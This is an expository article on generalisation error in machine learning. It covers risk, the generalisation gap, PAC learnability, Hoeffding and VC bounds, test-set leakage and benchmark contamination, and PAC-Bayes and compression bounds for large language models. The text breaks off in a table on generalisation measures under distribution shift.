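# Generalisation error, and how to measure learning when training and test data differ

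## What generalisation error is and what it assumes

Generalisation error is the expected loss of a trained model on fresh examples from the distribution that produced its training data. For a spam filter trained on ten thousand labelled emails, it is the share the filter would misclassify in an unlimited supply of new emails of the same kind. Nobody has such a supply to compute the error exactly, so much of the mathematical theory of machine learning deals with estimating it or proving an upper bound on it.

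Generalisation error is a concept from supervised learning, in which a learning method receives examples, each an input x paired with its correct output y, and returns a rule that predicts y from x. The rule is called a model, predictor or hypothesis. Its users want to know how well it will predict on new inputs, but they can learn this from the training examples only if the new inputs resemble the old ones in some definite sense. Learning theory has mostly adopted a very strict sense, in which old and new examples come from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, the generalisation error is the error a user should expect on new examples. If the distribution changes, the generalisation error still describes the old distribution but may be badly wrong for the new one.

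### Loss, risk and the generalisation gap

A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction, given the correct output. Let P stand for the training distribution, the probability distribution over pairs (x, y) that supplies the training examples. The risk of a model h under P is its expected loss there, in other words the average penalty over all pairs when each pair counts as often as P produces it:

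$$R(h,P)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(h(x),y)$$

The generalisation error of a trained model is its risk under P.

The formula leaves the choice of loss open, so the same quantity can be used for very different tasks. In classification, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the probability of a mistake. In regression, where the output is a number such as a house price, the common choice is the squared difference between prediction and truth, so the risk is the mean squared error. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by giving a probability to every token that might come next. Its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01. Scaling laws for language models, as Jeon and Van Roy (2024) describe them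 in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, give the rate at which this loss falls on unseen text as computing power and data grow.

The learner itself sees only a training set S of n examples. What it can compute is the average training loss, also called the empirical risk:

$$\hat R_S(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

The standard assumption is that the examples in S are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Ten scans of the same patient are not independent. Neither are neighbouring tokens in one document, so for text it is more sensible to treat each whole document as a draw. If the distribution drifts during data collection, the examples are not identically distributed.

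If h is chosen before looking at S, its average loss on S is an unbiased estimate of its risk. That guarantee doesn't hold for a trained model, because the learner chose it for its low loss on S. *Generalization*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates the problem with two students who prepare for an exam using old papers. One memorises every past answer, so she scores 100% on repeated questions but may be unable to answer new ones. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and scores about 90% on any paper, old or new. Training loss is like the score on old papers, so it would wrongly rank the memoriser first.

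The generalisation gap is the generalisation error minus the average training loss, R(h, P) − R̂_S(h). (*Dive into Deep Learning* subtracts the other way round, so its gap has the opposite sign.) A small gap does not prove that a model is good. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained neural network, which does about equally badly on the training set and on new data, so its gap is close to zero even though its generalisation error can be very large. The gap equals the generalisation error only when the training loss is zero.

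Authors use "generalisation error" for both the risk and the gap. The two works just named mean the risk. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) uses the term for the gap, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) treats "generalization error" and "generalization gap" as synonyms. *The Method of Gaps* (2024) also uses it for a difference, but one averaged over training sets. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) prefers "gap" but warns that others call the same thing "generalization error" or even "excess risk". The ambiguity matters when checking a claim. Suppose a model has a training error of 20% and a theorem bounds its "generalisation error" by 3%. If the term means the risk, the model errs on at most 3% of new cases, which would be surprising. If it means the gap, the model errs on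 at most 23%. From here on, "generalisation error" means the risk under P, and "gap" means the difference between that risk and the training error.

### Excess risk

A generalisation error of 6% may be excellent or poor, depending on the lowest error achievable. When labels are noisy, even the best possible rule makes mistakes. The lowest risk any rule can achieve is called the Bayes risk, written R\*. A trained model's excess risk is its risk minus R\*.

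Part of the excess comes from the hypothesis class H, the set of models the learning method can choose from. A method that fits straight lines cannot return a curve, however much data it receives. Let h° be the model in H with the lowest risk, and ĥ the model that the learner returned. Then

$$R(\hat h,P)-R^*=\underbrace{R(\hat h,P)-R(h^\circ,P)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{R(h^\circ,P)-R^*}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

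Suppose the best conceivable rule errs on 3% of cases, the best straight-line rule on 5%, and the rule the learner found on 6%. The excess risk is 3 percentage points, of which 2 are approximation error and 1 is estimation error. More data can reduce only the estimation error. A richer class of rules can reduce the approximation error, but it usually increases the estimation error for the same amount of data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David therefore discuss error decomposition in the chapter of *Understanding Machine Learning* on the trade-off between bias and complexity.

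The meaning of "excess risk" also varies between papers. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* measures it against the best model in the class, which makes it the estimation error above. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (Geisa, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for the approximation error.

Estimation error and the gap are close relatives, and a short piece of algebra shows why theorists put so much work into bounding the gap. Add and subtract the training losses of both models:

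$$R(\hat h,P)-R(h^\circ,P)=\big[R(\hat h,P)-\hat R_S(\hat h)\big]+\big[\hat R_S(\hat h)-\hat R_S(h^\circ)\big]+\big[\hat R_S(h^\circ)-R(h^\circ,P)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gap. The second is zero or negative if the learner returned the model in H with the lowest training loss, a strategy called empirical risk minimisation. The third averages to zero over training sets because h° does not depend on S. So the average estimation error of a learner that uses empirical risk minimisation is no larger than its average gap.

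### Learnability

Fixing a loss and a distribution P gives every learner the same goal, low risk under P, and puts all learners on one scale. A decision tree and a neural network share few internal parts that would be useful to compare, but their error rates, say 7% and 5%, can be compared directly. The scale applies only to that loss and distribution. If one language model has a log loss of 2.1 on legal texts and another has 2.4 on chat messages, those figures don't establish which model is better.

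Risk also made it possible to define what it means for something to be learnable at all. The statistical half of that definition goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*; Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the results in draft form in July 1966 and published the proofs in the 1971 paper. Bernoulli's theorem already guaranteed that the frequency of a single event in independent trials approaches its probability. Take the event "model h makes a mistake". Its frequency in the training set is the training error and its probability is the generalisation error, so for one fixed model Bernoulli's theorem would do. But a learner picks its model after seeing the data, from a whole class of candidates, and with enough candidates some will look good by luck. What the learner needs is for the frequencies of all the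 events in a class 𝒜 to approach their probabilities together. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that, for n ≥ 2/ε²,

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\big|\nu_n(A)-P(A)\big|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}$$

Here ν_n(A) is the frequency of event A in n independent draws from P. The growth function m(r) is the largest number of different subsets that events of the class can pick out from any r points. It either equals 2^r for every r or never exceeds r^k + 1 for some constant k. In the second case, the exponential factor shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so the right-hand side goes to zero as n increases. The events "x lies at or below a threshold" on a line have m(r) = r + 1, so they fall in the second case. The open subsets of an interval can pick out every subset of any sample, so m(r) = 2^r and the inequality gives no useful bound.

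Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, contributed the computational half by asking what a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. In his model, the learner calls a routine that returns positive examples of a concept, drawn from a distribution D, and it can also ask an oracle whether a particular case is an example of the concept. A class of concepts is learnable if one polynomial-time algorithm succeeds for every concept in the class and every D. The algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − 1/k, it returns a rule with no false positives and with false negatives on at most a fraction 1/k of D, where the user chooses k. Valiant noted that separate parameters for the probability of failure and the error rate would be more precise, and that some settings would require allowing both kinds of error.

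With those changes the definition becomes what textbooks call probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In words: given enough examples, the learner will probably return a model that is approximately correct, whichever distribution the examples come from. In symbols, and leaving aside the limit on running time, a hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there are a learner f and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, every n ≥ m(ε, δ), and every P under which some model in H has zero risk,

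$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\big(R(f(S),P)\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

P^n denotes n independent draws from P. "Approximately" refers to the tolerance ε, and "probably" refers to δ, the permitted chance of an unlucky training set. If no model in H is perfect, the learner must instead achieve a risk within ε of the best in the class. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that, computation aside, a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

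Their first example illustrates the assumption about distributions. The concept is "medium build" for men, which they define as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", so it forms a rectangle on a plot of weight against height. The learner does not know the rectangle's edges. It sees randomly chosen men with their labels and simply draws the tightest rectangle around those labelled "medium build".

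This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so all its mistakes fall in the margin between the two. We can mark off a strip along the inside of each of the true rectangle's four sides, just wide enough to have probability ε/4 under P. (If the whole rectangle has a probability below ε, the error is below ε anyway.) When the sample contains at least one man in every strip, the margin lies within the strips and the error is at most ε. A given strip stays empty through n independent draws with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^n, so the chance that any of the four stays empty is at most 4e^(−εn/4). This bound falls to δ once n reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, a sample of 176 men is enough, whatever the distribution of heights and weights in the population.

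In the proof, P determines both how likely the sample is to reach each strip and how much error a missed strip adds. A strip that the sample is likely to miss therefore adds little error. This may no longer hold if we apply the learned rectangle to the members of a volleyball club, where most men of medium build may stand just under six feet. A strip at the top edge that held 1% of the original population could hold a third of the club. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't bound the error on the club.

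In the PAC definition, "every distribution" means any P, provided the training set and the later cases both come from that same P. Even when this condition holds, bounds of this type are loose for deep neural networks. Jeon and Van Roy suspect this is because the bounds must hold for any data distribution and for every model in the class at once.

### The formula with two expectations

Geisa and colleagues wrote the error of a learner in a way that keeps the two roles of the distribution apart. Let Q be the evaluation distribution, the one on which people judge or use the model (their own symbol for it is P with the subscript X,Y). Let the training set **S**ₙ come from a distribution of its own. The error of learner f is then

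$$\mathcal{E}_f(\mathbf{S}_n)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{S}_n\sim P_{\mathbf{S}_n}}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\,\ell\big(f(\mathbf{S}_n)(X),\,Y\big)\big]\Big]$$

In the formula, f(**S**ₙ) is the model trained on the training set **S**ₙ, and the inner expectation averages its loss over evaluation examples. The result is the target error, the risk of that one model under Q. The outer expectation averages this risk over all the training sets that the learner might have received. If ten research groups run the same method on ten different samples, they get ten models with ten different risks. The outer expectation describes the method rather than any one of these models, so someone about to deploy a particular model should care mostly about the inner expectation.

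Classical theory enters with one further line:

$$P_{\mathbf{S}_n}=Q^n$$

The assumption is that the training set consists of n independent draws from the same distribution as the one in the inner expectation. Then P = Q, so the target error becomes the generalisation error, and the whole expression becomes the learner's average generalisation error. Geisa and colleagues call this assumption strong and often implicit. In the PAC definition above, the only sign of it is that the letter P appears in two places.

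The formula is still well defined without that line, and the general framework of Geisa and colleagues allows the two distributions to be unrelated. But if nothing links P and Q, there is no reason to think that data from P are informative about losses under Q. Dive into Deep Learning says that without some assumption linking the two, "we would be dead in the water." Geisa and colleagues list among their framework's limitations that it contains no theorem on when a given learner can solve a given problem of this kind.

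They also say that generalisation error gives a way to evaluate any learning problem in which the training and evaluation distributions match, and they propose their own quantity, learning efficiency, for when the distributions differ. Their description of generalisation error seems right, since excess risk, uniform convergence and PAC learnability are all defined using R(h, P). Expected loss is still meaningful under distribution shift, the general name for any difference between P and Q. The target error is also an expected loss, and it is often exactly what a user wants to know, but it is difficult to obtain.

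### A classifier with two groups

A constructed example makes the difference concrete. A classifier meets inputs from two groups. It errs on 4% of inputs from group A, which is common in the training data, and on 40% of inputs from group B, which is rare there. The training distribution P is 95% A and 5% B, so the generalisation error is

$$0.95\times 4\%+0.05\times 40\%=3.8\%+2.0\%=5.8\%$$

In use, the two groups turn out to be equally common. Under this evaluation distribution Q the target error is

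$$0.5\times 4\%+0.5\times 40\%=2\%+20\%=22\%$$

The classifier and its error rates within each group are the same in both lines. Only the mixture of groups has changed, which is one of the milder kinds of shift. The classifier makes about 58 mistakes per thousand cases from P, 38 of them on group A, and about 220 per thousand cases from Q, 200 of them on group B. If q is the share of group B, the error is 4% + 36% × q, so it doubles from its value under P when group B grows from 5% of the cases to about 21%.

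More careful testing on data from P alone would not bring the overall error estimate any closer to 22%, the error rate in use. A test set of a million fresh examples from P would put the error very near 5.8%, and a PAC guarantee with ε set at 6% would be true of this classifier, but both results apply only to P.

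## Estimating and bounding the error when training and test data match

When new data come from the same distribution P as the training data, we can estimate a model's generalisation error directly by keeping some labelled examples out of training and measuring the trained model's error rate on them. This works for any model, however complicated. Learning theory also offers bounds computed from the training data alone, but their value depends heavily on which models the learner could have returned.

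### The held-out test

Developers first split the labelled examples at random into training, validation and test sets. The learner fits models on the training set, and the developers use the validation set to choose between them. They then freeze the chosen model, run it once on the test set and report its average loss there. Examples that belong together, such as ten scans of one patient, should all go into the same set. The number of patients is then a safer measure of the sample size than the number of scans.

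Suppose the test set T has t examples and the losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_t on them lie between 0 and 1. Since T played no part in choosing the model h, these losses are independent draws with mean R(h, P), or R for short. Let R̂_T be their average. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\hat R_T-R\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-st\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{s\sum_i(\ell_i-R)}=e^{-st\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\,e^{s(\ell_i-R)}\le e^{-st\varepsilon+ts^2/8}$$

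The equality holds because the losses are independent. The last step is Hoeffding's lemma, which limits each factor to e^(s²/8) because each loss stays within an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2tε²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which doubles the probability:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_T-R|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2t\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{so with confidence }1-\delta,\quad |\hat R_T-R|<\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

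With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with a half-width of √(3.69/20,000), or 1.4 percentage points. A model that gets 600 of the 10,000 wrong therefore has a generalisation error between 4.6% and 7.4%, at that confidence level. Halving the width takes four times as many examples. The interval is wide because the inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1. For an error rate near 6%, the usual normal approximation gives about ±0.5 points.

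The interval gets wider if the developers use the test set to pick the best of several models. With k models, all fixed in advance, and t test examples, the chance that at least one score is off by ε or more is at most 2k·e^(−2tε²). For 1,000 models and 10,000 test examples, this gives an interval of ±2.3 points, which covers whichever model they pick. A million models would widen it only to ±3.0 points, because the width depends on k only through its logarithm.

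People with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train ten models with a different part left out each time, test each model on the part it didn't see, and average the ten errors. This uses every example for both training and testing, but because the average covers ten different models, it is a better estimate of the training method's typical error than of the error of the one model that goes into use.

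### Leakage and reuse of the test set

All of these intervals assume that the test examples had no influence on the model. Leakage violates this assumption by letting information about the test examples reach the training process. Sometimes copies of the same example end up in both the training and test sets. Less obviously, an analyst can cause leakage by picking the input variables that correlate best with the labels in the whole data set before splitting it. The chosen variables then already fit the test labels by luck, so the test score will be too good.

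Repeated testing is another route, since each published score reveals a little about the test labels. The ±2.3 points above covers 1,000 models fixed in advance, but not a model built from their scores. Suppose there are two classes and 10,000 test examples, and someone who never sees the labels submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. They then reverse the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 1,000. Each classifier is now right on about 50.4% of the test examples, and the vote combines these small advantages to reach about 60%. On fresh examples the vote is right half the time, so its test score is about ten points too high.

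In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined how much damage this does in practice, using 120 classification competitions on Kaggle. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the competition, and a private part, on which their scores stay hidden until the end. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be better than their private ones. Most of these splits are random, so the comparison also avoids a problem with the recreated ImageNet test set, whose new images may have come from a slightly different distribution.

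Roelofs and colleagues found very little overfitting. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, with between 5,859 and 35,247 submissions each, private accuracy rose along with public accuracy. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the two differed by only about one point. In most of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average difference was within two points of zero, and it was positive about as often as negative. Of the five competitions with larger differences, one had a split that was not i.i.d., one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and the others had very small test sets. A finer statistical test showed more discrepancies than chance alone would produce, but they were small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

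This evidence is reassuring, but it comes from people who had good reason to be careful. The private score decided the winner, so a contestant who tuned a model to the public leaderboard risked losing. A developer who wants a high score on a public benchmark doesn't have that reason, because there is no hidden second score.

### Test items in the training data

The Kaggle contestants never saw the test labels, but language models train on text from the public internet, which may contain a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it breaks the independence assumption before the model is tested.

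OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and has to produce a change that passes tests it cannot see. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so a judge model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original human fix, or specific wording from the problem statement, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one fix, including line numbers, from little more than the problem's identifier.

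The audit also found faults in the tests. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and judged that 59.4% of them had serious defects in the tests or the description. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore faulty, while the best model at the time, with a score of 80.9%, left only about 95 unsolved. Faulty tests lower scores, but contamination can raise them even on these problems, since a model that remembers the original fix may know the unmentioned function name and pass a test that a good programmer would fail.

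OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but it doesn't say by how many points, so nobody can correct the old scores by subtracting a known amount. The leading score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Even for an uncontaminated set of 500 independent problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±6.1 points for a single score, and these 500 are hardly independent because they came from only 12 projects. Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise, but no interval of this kind accounts for contamination.

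OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its checks found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI later noted that the pass rate of frontier models on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Problems from public code carry the same risk, so privately written test items protect better for anyone who can afford them.

### Bounds from the training data

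Some users have no labelled examples to spare for a held-out test, and such a test doesn't explain why a model generalises. Each bound below is the average training loss plus a margin for the gap. All assume losses between 0 and 1 and n training examples drawn i.i.d. from P, and four of the five hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

**Finite class.** If the hypothesis class H is finite, we can apply the one-sided Hoeffding inequality to each model in it and add up the failure probabilities. For every h in H at once,

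$$R(h,P)\le\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Hoeffding's inequality requires the i.i.d. assumption here, as it does for the held-out test. This bound has an additional term, ln|H|, because the model is chosen after seeing the data.

A network with 25 million 32-bit parameters has 2^800,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 555 million. With a million training examples, dividing by two million and taking the square root gives a margin of 16.7, which is useless because the error always lies between 0 and 1. If the learner can only return models that it can describe in 1,000 bits, in a code fixed before it sees the data, then ln|H| is 693, and with δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. With a million examples, the margin is below 1 only if the description is at most about 2.9 million bits long, or 0.12 bits per network parameter.

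**VC dimension.** An infinite class can still have a finite VC dimension d, and it can then label 2n points in at most (2en/d)^d ways (for 2n ≥ d). Put into the inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis from the previous section, this gives

$$R(h,P)\le\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{8\big(d\ln(2en/d)+\ln(4/\delta)\big)}{n}}$$

For the rectangles in the medium-build example, d is 4, so with a million examples the margin is 2.2 percentage points. The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Because all 2n examples are i.i.d., swapping an example with its counterpart in the second sample changes no probabilities, so we only have to count the ways the class can label 2n points. If the class can produce every labelling of those points, as a very large network might, the margin is 330 percentage points, which is again useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

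**Rademacher complexity.** This quantity measures how well a class can match pure noise on the training inputs actually seen. (It returns below in testable learning, where the learner runs a similar check for a change of distribution.) Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and let

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i),\qquad R(h,P)\le\hat R_S(h)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

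A class with a single model has Rad_S = 0, since the signs cancel on average. A class that contains a model for every possible pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample has Rad_S = ½, which makes the margin larger than 1. The proof again swaps examples with those in an imaginary second sample, and it also needs independence to limit how much any single example can change the result.

**Algorithmic stability.** The previous three bounds depend on the class, whereas stability is a property of the learning method f. A method is β-stable if replacing any one training example changes the loss of the resulting model by at most β on every possible example. Its average gap is then at most β:

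$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R(f(S),P)-\hat R_S(f(S))\big]\le\beta$$

To prove the bound, let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set with example i replaced by a fresh draw z′. Because the examples are i.i.d., the loss of f(S) on its own example i has the same distribution as the loss of f(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on z′. The expected gap is therefore the expected difference between the losses of f(S) and f(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on the same example z′, and stability limits that difference to β. Bounds that hold with high probability have extra terms. For methods with a strong penalty on large parameters, β shrinks roughly as 1/n. A learner that memorises its examples can get an example right when it is in the training set and wrong when it is removed, so its β may be as large as 1.

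**PAC-Bayes.** Here the learner returns a probability distribution ρ over models, called the posterior, and draws a model from it for each prediction. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes another distribution π, the prior. For all ρ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}R(h,P)\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. As in Hoeffding's proof, the i.i.d. assumption lets an expectation over the whole sample split into n factors. If the prior is a poor guess, the bound is loose but still valid. Choosing the prior after looking at S makes the stated guarantee invalid.

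If the posterior puts all its weight on one model h, the divergence equals ln(1/π(h)). *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) starts from a closely related bound for a countable class, which replaces ln|H| in the finite-class bound with ln(1/π(h)). If we give a model with an L-bit description a prior probability of 2^(−L), this term becomes 0.693·L. The network with 25 million parameters then gets the margin of 1.9 points if training finds a setting with a 1,000-bit description, even if the network belongs to a large class.

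### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether large networks are restricted enough for the class-based bounds to apply. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. Standard image networks still reached zero training error with the same architecture and optimiser that worked on the true labels. Their error on new pictures was about 90%, the same as guessing, so the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points. The same kinds of networks classified most new pictures correctly when trained on the true labels.

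Any bound on the gap that is the same for true and random labels must therefore be at least 0.9 for both. This rules out VC dimension as an explanation, since it depends only on the class. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, because a network that can fit arbitrary labels can also match almost any pattern of coin tosses. A β-stable method has to be β-stable on every training set, including one with random labels, so β must also be at least about 0.9 for these networks.

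The theorems remain correct, and the experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the model that training found. To memorise 50,000 random labels from ten classes, a model needs at least 50,000 × log₂10 bits on average, about 166,000. With 50,000 examples, the description-length bound then gives a margin of 1.07, which is useless, as it should be for a model that has learned nothing. A network trained on true labels might have a much shorter description, which would give it a much smaller margin.

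In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed problems on which the test error is small, yet even a bound restricted to the models that training reaches is nearly useless. Their result applies to bounds that must hold for all those models at once, so it gave theorists further reason to study how compressible an individual model is.

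### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds for language models

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed PAC-Bayes bounds below 1 for randomised networks with many more parameters than training examples. Researchers call such bounds non-vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that a vacuous bound is trivial, for instance an upper limit above 100% on a classification error.

Language models posed two new difficulties, because their log loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a document are not independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) capped the loss by mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's predictions, and handled the dependence by treating whole documents as the i.i.d. examples. They also trained models in a highly compressible form, and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained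 language models, up to nearly a billion parameters. But such models can have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and Finzi and colleagues say the compression required, more than a hundredfold, severely degrades the model.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. They used martingale inequalities, which allow each term in a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. With far more data points, they could compress the models less and still obtain non-vacuous bounds, for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. However, their bound applies to the loss the model would have if each training token were redrawn from the true distribution while the text before it stayed fixed. Because the contexts still come from the training set, this is not the generalisation error on new documents.

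Finzi and colleagues bound the same quantity more tightly. They consider models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data for a given amount of computing, about 20 tokens per parameter. Their illustration stores 3 bits per parameter and uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The complexity C is then (1/20) × 3 × ln 2, or roughly 0.1 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Their margin has four parts:

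$$\underbrace{C\ln V}_{\approx 1.2}+\underbrace{\Sigma\sqrt C}_{\approx 0.03}+\underbrace{\sqrt{2C}}_{\approx 0.5}+\underbrace{\text{loss from rounding}}_{\approx 0.1}\approx 1.8\ \text{nats per token}$$

V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The training loss is around 2 nats and the bound is about 3.8, against 10.8 for uniform guessing, so the bound is non-vacuous but loose. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 7 for the correct token, and a loss of 3.8 to about 1 in 45. The bound also applies to a rounded and smoothed copy of the model rather than the original. The trend with model size is more useful than the bound's value. Σ and the loss from rounding both fall as models grow, so the margin shrinks even though the number of parameters rises.

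*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) encodes a model by recording how it was trained instead of listing its parameters. A student model generates candidate batches of training text, and a stronger teacher model picks one for the student to train on. The code records only which candidate the teacher picked. Anyone with the code, the same starting model and the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, repeat the training and recover the student. Each choice takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits to record, so the code grows quickly only while the student's predictions still differ a lot from the teacher's.

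For models with the most efficient balance of size and data, this takes about 1 bit per parameter. In the illustration above, 1 bit with no loss from compression would reduce the margin from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues report that their actual PAC-Bayes bounds for billion-parameter models are tighter than bounds based on 4-bit rounding would be even if the rounding did no harm, and that their bounds tighten as models grow. However, they compress the student, which follows its teacher closely but is a different model.

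When training changes a pretrained model only slightly, a prior based on that model can tighten the bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses such a prior, so its complexity term counts only the update. A prompt has an even shorter description. Fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 541 nats, which by the finite-class formula gives a margin of 5 points with 100,000 labelled examples. With 200 examples the margin is above 100 points and the bound is vacuous, so *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* replaces the uniform prior with more informative ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gets a tighter result by using an inequality with an adjustable parameter, which the analyst can optimise without holding out data or adding a penalty to the bound. It still requires n i.i.d.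 samples.

A held-out test is usually the better choice for someone who only needs a number for the error. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) gives a bound that depends on how many internal features a frozen model uses, and that becomes non-vacuous at about 50,000 evaluation samples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that a plain Hoeffding bound on the same model would be tighter, but defend theirs as a way to connect generalisation to the model's internal structure. With 50,000 fresh examples and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives ±0.6 percentage points.

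### Which measures predict the gap

A bound far too large to be useful as a guarantee might still rank models correctly, giving higher values to those with larger gaps. Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). They trained large numbers of networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number images, while varying settings such as the learning rate, and checked how well about 40 measures, each computed without test data, ranked the networks by their gaps. PAC-Bayes bounds did well, as did some measures of sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Many measures based on the size of the parameters did badly, and some tended to give higher values to networks with smaller gaps.

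The same year, Dziugaite and colleagues objected that an average over many comparisons can hide serious failures. A measure may rank models well when the network's width varies but fail when the learning rate varies. They argued that a good measure should work in every such environment, including the one where it performs worst. This demand is fair because a developer usually compares models that differ in one or two known settings, and a good average over other settings doesn't help with that comparison.

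Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to changed images in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10: a simple three-layer network, ResNetV2-32 and Network in Network. Across training runs they varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, and for Network in Network also the depth and width. They computed 40 measures for each trained network from ordinary CIFAR-10 data, then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted copies of the test pictures, and CIFAR-10-P, a set of sequences of slightly perturbed ones. Here P is the clean pictures and Q the altered ones. The quantity to predict was training accuracy minus accuracy under Q.

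Their main score is Kendall's rank correlation, computed among runs that differ in only one setting and then averaged. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for chance and −1 for a reversed ranking. The table gives the average for each family of measures, first for the gap on clean test pictures and then for the gap on CIFAR-10-C.

| Family of measures | Three-layer network | ResNetV2-32 | Network in Network |
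|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, including PAC-Bayes | 0.054 → 0.034 | 0.126 → 0.101 | −0.016 → 0.172 |
| Optimisation (size and noise of gradients) | 0.006 → 0.043 | 0.064 → 0.108 | −0.086 → 0.237 |
| Calibration (match of confidence and accuracy) | −0.005 → 0.044 | 0.062 → 0.092 | −0.016 → 0.355 |
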